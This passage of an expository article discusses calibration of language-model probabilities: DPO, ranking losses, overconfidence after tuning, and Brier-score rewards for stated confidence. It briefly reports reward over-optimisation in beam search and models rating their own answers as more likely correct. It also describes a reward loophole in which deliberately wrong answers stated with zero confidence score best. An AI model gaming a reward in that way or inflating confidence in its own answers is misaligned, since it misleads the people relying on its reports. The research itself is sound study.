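Rafailov and colleagues ran a larger search experiment on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Beam search with k = 5 raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15% over k = 1. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long, whereas wide beams in translation had made outputs too short. The researchers attribute the failure in summarisation to over-optimisation, in which search finds outputs that score well on the learned reward without being good.

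DPO also tends to lower the probability of the answers people preferred. This sounds like a fault, but it follows from the mathematics. Averaged over the reference model's own outputs, the log-ratio is

$$\sum_y P_0(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)} = -\text{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P)$$

which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the example with two answers it is 0.6 × (−1.27) + 0.4 × 0.73, or −0.47. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers lose probability on average, and the lost probability goes to outputs outside the data. The same equation means that preference training raises the log loss on text like the reference model's. If the reference model predicted human text perfectly, any preference training that changed it would make it a worse predictor.

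### Training sequence scores to rank

Some researchers have trained models to rank whole outputs by quality. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, start with a model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood and generate several candidates for each training example. They measure how similar each candidate is to the human answer, using the network's internal representations, and continue training with a loss such as

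$$\max\big(0,\; m - \log P(\text{better}) + \log P(\text{worse})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better candidate is at least e^m times as probable as the worse one. *BRIO* (2022) uses a version for ranked lists, in which the required gap grows with the distance between two candidates in the ranking.

Zhao and colleagues call this calibration, by which they mean that more probable outputs should be better. Ordinarily, calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. Carla, who squared Ann's chances of rain, would count as well calibrated in Zhao and colleagues' sense because she ranked the days correctly. The loss can also damage ordinary calibration. If people use two wordings equally often but one happens to be closer to the single human answer in the data, training pushes the probability of that wording above the other's.

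On four summarisation datasets, the ranking loss raised average ROUGE by 4.3% relative to the fine-tuned model. A variant that made the required gap proportional to the difference in quality gained 3.6%, so knowing the size of the difference didn't help. Zhao and colleagues also report that the trained models no longer needed a carefully chosen beam size, length normalisation or a block on repeated phrases. This result is close to what Huang and Yuan wanted from utilities, except that the method ranks complete outputs and needs a new objective to do so. Predicting text still mattered, since choosing the version of the model with the best perplexity gave a gain of 4.9%, compared with 4.0% for choosing by ROUGE.

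### Calibration before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU. The paper measured calibration error over all four options of each question, not just the chosen one. Chat models normally receive text in a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, so the paper tested the tuned versions with and without that template. The table shows averages over the six models.

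| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, same prompt as base | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The reported effects of tuning, a 3.7% gain in accuracy and a 13.1% increase in calibration error, are differences in percentage points. Calibration error roughly tripled, but the increase varied widely between models. It rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.062 to 0.384 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

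They also showed the tuned models an answer, described as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how confident the models were in it. When asked for the probability that the answer was true, the models gave figures 16 points higher on average if the answer was described as their own. With verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points. A forecast of correctness should depend only on the question and the answer, so these gaps are a clear sign that something else affects the models' stated confidence.

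Tuning doesn't remove all the information about correctness from a model's probabilities, though. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) studied 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The models were consistently overconfident, but among the more accurate ones, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. For example, a model that is 90% confident whenever it is right and 80% confident whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

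They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, which covered 14 models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

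Across models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC but no significant correlation with calibration error. Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. They used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold, and having models decline to answer below it substantially improved scores on a test that penalised wrong answers.

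Plaut and colleagues' result requires a common scale across questions, because the AUROC compares confidence on different questions. The scale needn't be calibrated, since the AUROC depends only on order, and in that respect the result seems to favour an ordinal reading. But Huang and Yuan's utilities only rank the tokens in one context, so they don't provide a common scale. The highest raw logit, without softmax, also predicted correctness, but less well for 10 of the 12 models on which Plaut and colleagues could test it.

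### Text, guesses and events

In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that much of this overconfidence isn't a failure of calibration. They say people use a model's probabilities for three different purposes, and no single distribution can serve them all.

| What the user wants | Probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| Text like people's own | However often writers say "heads", perhaps 80% |
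| The best guess about an unseen toss | 100% |
| The chance of the event | 70% |

Writers don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend mention a 2021 finding that language models associate bananas with green too strongly, presumably because people rarely say that a banana is yellow.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses heads on a random 70% of tosses is right only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. Training that rewards correct guesses therefore pushes the model's probability of heads above the coin's actual chance. If a calibrated reference model gives heads 70%, a correct guess earns 1 and β is 0.1, the expected reward is 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. At the KL-penalised optimum, the odds of heads are then e⁴, or about 55, times as high as in the reference model, and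 the model gives heads a probability of 99.2%, although the coin still lands heads 70% of the time.

Wagner and Abend call it a category error to expect the probability of a response to equal the probability that it is correct. They apply this criticism to an earlier paper that asked models to continue "The keys to the cabinet" and also asked them which word was most likely to come next, on the assumption that both prompts should give the same probabilities. But if "are" is the most common continuation, a good answer to the question is always "are", however often people write something else.

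The argument is strong for models trained on rewards but less convincing for base models. With greedy decoding, a calibrated model can make the best guess every time, so accuracy and calibration conflict only when training or use depends on random draws. Nakkiran and colleagues, among others, also found that base models are well calibrated on questions, even though the task is to give a best guess. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, the base and tuned models received the same prompt and only the tuned ones were badly calibrated, which suggests that the cause was the training, not the question format.

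Wagner and Abend's own analysis suggests a reason. They accept that a model's probabilities should match the probabilities of events when the text comes from someone who saw the outcome and reports it faithfully. Many questions in training text probably come with answers written by people who knew the answer.

### Stating a probability in words

Wagner and Abend's alternative is second-order prediction, in which the model writes the probability as part of its answer. If a user asks for the chance of heads, "70%" is the accurate reply, and training for accuracy does not reward exaggerating it. They call this "the only theoretically sound method" in the abstract on the conference site, but their longer preprint makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator.

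Current models often state probabilities inaccurately. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the chat template to ask tuned models to give a percentage for each answer option, the average calibration error was 0.61, compared with 0.22 for the probabilities of the answer letters. The models rated each option separately, which put the stated percentages at a disadvantage because they could add up to far more than 100%. Earlier, in 2023, Tian and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities can be inaccurate and that listing them is impractical for long outputs such as stories, but they regard the inaccuracy as a weakness of current models that further training could correct.

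Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide that training. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is better than admitting ignorance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) names this incentive to guess as a key limitation of the method. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer, and add a Brier score to the reward:

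$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary, as the expected scores show when the stated confidence is honest.

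| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 |

With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores better than an honest attempt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes this loophole and gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. The logarithmic score would also fail if it replaced the Brier score in the formula. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake made with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues' proof therefore requires a bounded score.

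In one study, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while training with a combined reward that included the Brier score improved both calibration and accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

This training turns the written number into a forecast, but not the token probabilities behind it. A model might write "70%" as its estimate of the chance that the answer is right, with a token probability of 99%. The 99% only describes how consistently the model gives that estimate.
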